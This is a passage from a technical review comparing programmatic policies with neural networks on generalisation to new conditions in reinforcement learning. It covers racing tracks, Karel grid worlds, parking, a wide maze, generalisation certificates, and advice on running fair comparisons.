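where V is its speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is its distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5. On the centre line, driving faster pays only while tan θ is below β. That allows angles of up to 45° under the original reward, but only 27° under the cautious one, so a car that is turning sharply has more reason to slow down.

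| Track | Program, lap time | Network with original reward | Network with cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (10 of 13 finished) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (9 of 13 finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (4 of 4 finished) |
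| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (4 of 4 finished) |

The last column includes only the networks that had learned their training track, 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. A builder can discard the others before deployment, because their failure is visible in training. The main drawback is having to train two to four times as many networks. All three of the 2018 programs finished the new tracks, but at 95% confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a success rate as low as 37%.

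The experiment shows that networks can generalise on this benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the reward made the difference, because the crash figures come from the 2018 study and the new networks may differ from the old ones in settings besides the reward. The networks trained on Aalborg also lapped faster than the program on all three of their tracks, so a policy can finish those tracks without being as slow as the program.

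Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs generalised only because they were less well optimised than the networks. If so, a program fast enough to lap G-Track-1 in 54 seconds should also crash on G-Track-2. Nobody seems to have tested such a program.

### Grid worlds with a small network

Karel programs receive information only about the robot's own square and its immediate surroundings. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network with 32 hidden units the same information, plus its last action. They trained it on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids and tested it on 100 × 100 grids. The table gives average scores on the large grids. A perfect score is 1.

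| Task | Program | Network with memory | Small network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb a staircase | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape from a maze | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Add a marker wherever there is one | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Pick up a marker in each corner | 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Pick up a marker from every square | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The small network matched the programs on two tasks and did far better on two more, while every policy failed on the last. Rajabpour and colleagues credit the limited view and the simpler network for these results. In a maze, for example, a robot that sees only its surroundings can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in mazes of this type of any size. But a limited view wasn't enough, because the network with memory had the same view and still failed.

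A decision tree without memory repeats one action forever in an open area. The network doesn't have to, because the last action serves as a one-step memory. It can alternate moves and turns, which takes the robot round a small square. It can't take exactly two steps between turns, because the last action is a move after both the first step and the second. A program with a loop can count the steps, but the four tasks that the network solved didn't require counting.

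The original study also included a network that sees the whole grid, and it too scored zero on the large grids. That score doesn't measure generalisation, because the network's input size depends on the grid size. Trivedi and colleagues therefore had to retrain it from scratch on the large grids, where it failed to learn.

The tuning was unequal as well. Rajabpour and colleagues tried 216 settings for their network, with three training runs each, and chose the best by training results. The program scores are averages over five runs from 2021, and the hill-climbing search of Carvalho and colleagues has since matched or beaten the method used in those runs. The experiment therefore shows that networks can solve four of these tasks at a much larger size, but a current program search might solve them too.

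### Parking, where both mostly failed

Inala and colleagues' state machine for parking had succeeded in every test run, even though the spaces were tighter than in training. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines with the same method and 15 networks with DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action. They tested every policy from 100 starts in each range of space sizes.

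| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Average share of training starts solved | 26% | 86% |
| Average share of test starts solved | 16% | 18% |

State machines do better in some rows and networks in others, and most of the differences on the test starts are weak evidence for either. Both perfect test results came from state machines, but this would happen 44% of the time if the two results were assigned at random among the 45 policies. The averages of 16% and 18% are too close to separate the methods. Rajabpour and colleagues also compare the drop from training to test, which is 10 percentage points for state machines and 68 for networks. But a policy can also have a small drop because it was already bad in training, as with a car that never moves.

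A better measure of generalisation is how many of the policies that had mastered the training task also mastered the test. Both state machines that had mastered the training task passed, but none of the six networks did. If all eight policies had been equally likely to generalise, the chance that the two successes were both state machines would have been 1 in 28. Eight policies is a very small sample, but this is the best evidence in the study that programs can generalise better. The racing experiment used the same filter, counting only networks that had learned their training track.

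However, 28 of the 30 searches failed to master even the training task. As in the original study, only the state machines had a teacher with access to the environment model. The networks learned from a new reward based on the distance to the exit, with a large bonus for success and an equally large penalty for an unsafe action.

### A maze that requires a longer memory

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that benchmarks should include tasks that require something that is hard for networks to learn, such as keeping a list of places still to explore. They propose a maze with corridors two squares wide, where following a wall is less reliable. Policies were trained on 20 × 20 mazes and tested on 100 × 100 ones.

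The program came from FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises a program and a scoring function selects the best versions. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, which examines every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. This finds a shortest path in a maze of any size. The program scored 1.00 on both the small and large mazes. A recurrent network, which has a memory, averaged 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones over 30 training runs.

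The result comes from a single FunSearch run, so it doesn't show how often FunSearch would find breadth-first search. Breadth-first search is known to work at any size, so relying on one run doesn't weaken the evidence that the algorithm generalises. The language model had also very likely seen the algorithm many times in its training data, while the network had to learn a strategy from rewards.

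A bigger problem is that the program could read the position of every wall and of the goal, and the instructions to the language model explained how. The network apparently perceived only the squares around it. Rajabpour and colleagues criticise this kind of unequal information in earlier work, and here it favours the program. Since the network failed even on small mazes, its scores are also better evidence about learning than about generalisation.

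### Whether a good policy exists and whether training finds it

In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a revised version of the study that appeared in 2026, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues argue that a type of policy can generalise if it includes one that works in the new conditions and the training method can find it. They conclude that networks can match or exceed programs on racing, Karel and parking. For parking, the 2025 figures support this only when performance is measured by the average share of test starts solved.

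The conditions nearly restate the problem, but they separate failures that need different remedies. A graph network with 30 rounds cannot compute shortest paths longer than 30 steps, as Ståhlberg and colleagues point out, so more training will not help it on longer paths. In parking, a network that receives its last action as input could represent the required back-and-forth movement, but training didn't find weights that work reliably in tighter spaces.

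Programs can fail in the same way. Trivedi and colleagues wrote a Karel program by hand that picks up the markers from every square, so their language can express a solution. Their search didn't find one, probably because the handwritten program is longer and more complex than most of the random programs used to train the search.

### Scoring generalisation with a certificate

A count of successes shows how often a policy fails but not where in the run it went wrong. The certificate of correct generalization from Subramanian and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is meant to locate the trouble. Its value C(s, i), for state s in task i, must be at least zero at safe states on a demonstration run, fall at each step towards the goal by more than a fixed amount for that task, and be negative at unsafe states. A fourth condition links the tasks: C must be higher at the goal of each task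 than at the start of the next. (The printed formula for this condition compares one goal with the next goal, but the explanation and the training procedure compare it with the next start.)

A planner generates the certificate's training data by producing many runs for the training tasks. Some runs reach the goal, and others hit an obstacle, which provides examples of unsafe states. The certificate is a recurrent network trained to reduce the sum of four penalties, one for each condition. For example, if C should fall by 1 but goes from 10 to 9.5, the penalty is 0.5. The researchers join runs from successive tasks into one long sequence so the network can also learn how C should change between tasks.

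They then run each agent on unseen tasks and measure the percentage of states that violate the conditions. Their theorem covers only the demonstration runs, so it gives no guarantee for these tasks.

The experiments used a simulated car, a two-jointed robot arm and a seven-jointed arm, with ten runs per method. Each new task moved the start, the goal or both by a fixed amount. Methods with lower violation rates solved more unseen tasks. Standard reinforcement learning did badly throughout. The neural methods GenRL and VariBAD had consistently low violation rates in tasks without obstacles. Most methods did badly when there were obstacles, and some runs had violation rates above 90%.

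Part of this agreement comes from the scoring, because a collision makes the run a failure and also makes every later step count as a violation. If a car hits an obstacle at step 6 of a 30-step run, the remaining 24 steps alone give a violation rate of 80%, even if there were no violations before the crash. The tests without obstacles are therefore better evidence that the certificate itself measures something useful.

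The experiments also included Inala and colleagues' state machines, trained on the same tasks as the networks. These state machines could have at most two modes, one fewer than the parking policy shown earlier, so this is not a strong test of programs either.

The condition that links the tasks creates a further difficulty for long task families. Suppose C starts at 100 and has to fall by more than 1 per step, and each task takes 20 steps. C then falls by more than 20 per task, so by the end of the fifth task it would be negative at a safe state, which breaks the rule for safe states. The conditions can therefore hold for at most four tasks, even if the agent solves every task perfectly.

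The definition allows a smaller drop for later tasks. If the required drop halves from each task to the next, C needs to fall by only slightly more than 40 in total, however many tasks there are. But a network trained on the first few tasks would have to extend this pattern correctly to the unseen ones. If it doesn't, the count will include violations caused by the certificate rather than the agent.

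### How to run a fair comparison

1. Choose the new conditions before training, and include several kinds of change. Tong et al. (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, found that language models trained to find shortest paths coped well with unseen maps but consistently failed on longer routes. A test of only one of these changes would have given a misleading picture. The results for each kind should also stay separate. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares robot policies under new backgrounds, distracting objects and new objects to handle, and all the policies had low success rates with new objects. An overall average could hide this.

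2. Give programs and networks the same information. If it is unclear how much the information matters, train both with the full map and both with only a local view. A builder can then see whether the map or the form of the policy makes the difference.

3. Do the same with the reward. The racing study has results for programs under the original reward and for networks under both rewards, but none for programs under the cautious one. All four should come from new training runs, with every other setting unchanged.

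4. Spend the same effort on tuning both, use current methods for both, and choose the settings only by performance on training tasks. Manual repairs count as tuning. When Trivedi and colleagues asked people to improve their Karel programs, three edits raised the average reward by 97%. If the editors have seen a program fail in the new conditions, those conditions are no longer a fair test.

5. Train many policies of each type and report every run, including those that failed in training. The report should give the share that learned the training task and the share of these that generalised. With 30 policies on each side and success rates near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a 95% margin of about 25 percentage points. Testing each policy from more starts does not replace training more policies, because one lucky training run can produce a hundred successes.

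6. Test all the policies on the same fresh set of tasks, and make it large enough to reveal rare failures. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) scores each program by its worst result over several random game levels. This exposes weaknesses that an average can hide, although finding rare failures still takes many levels.
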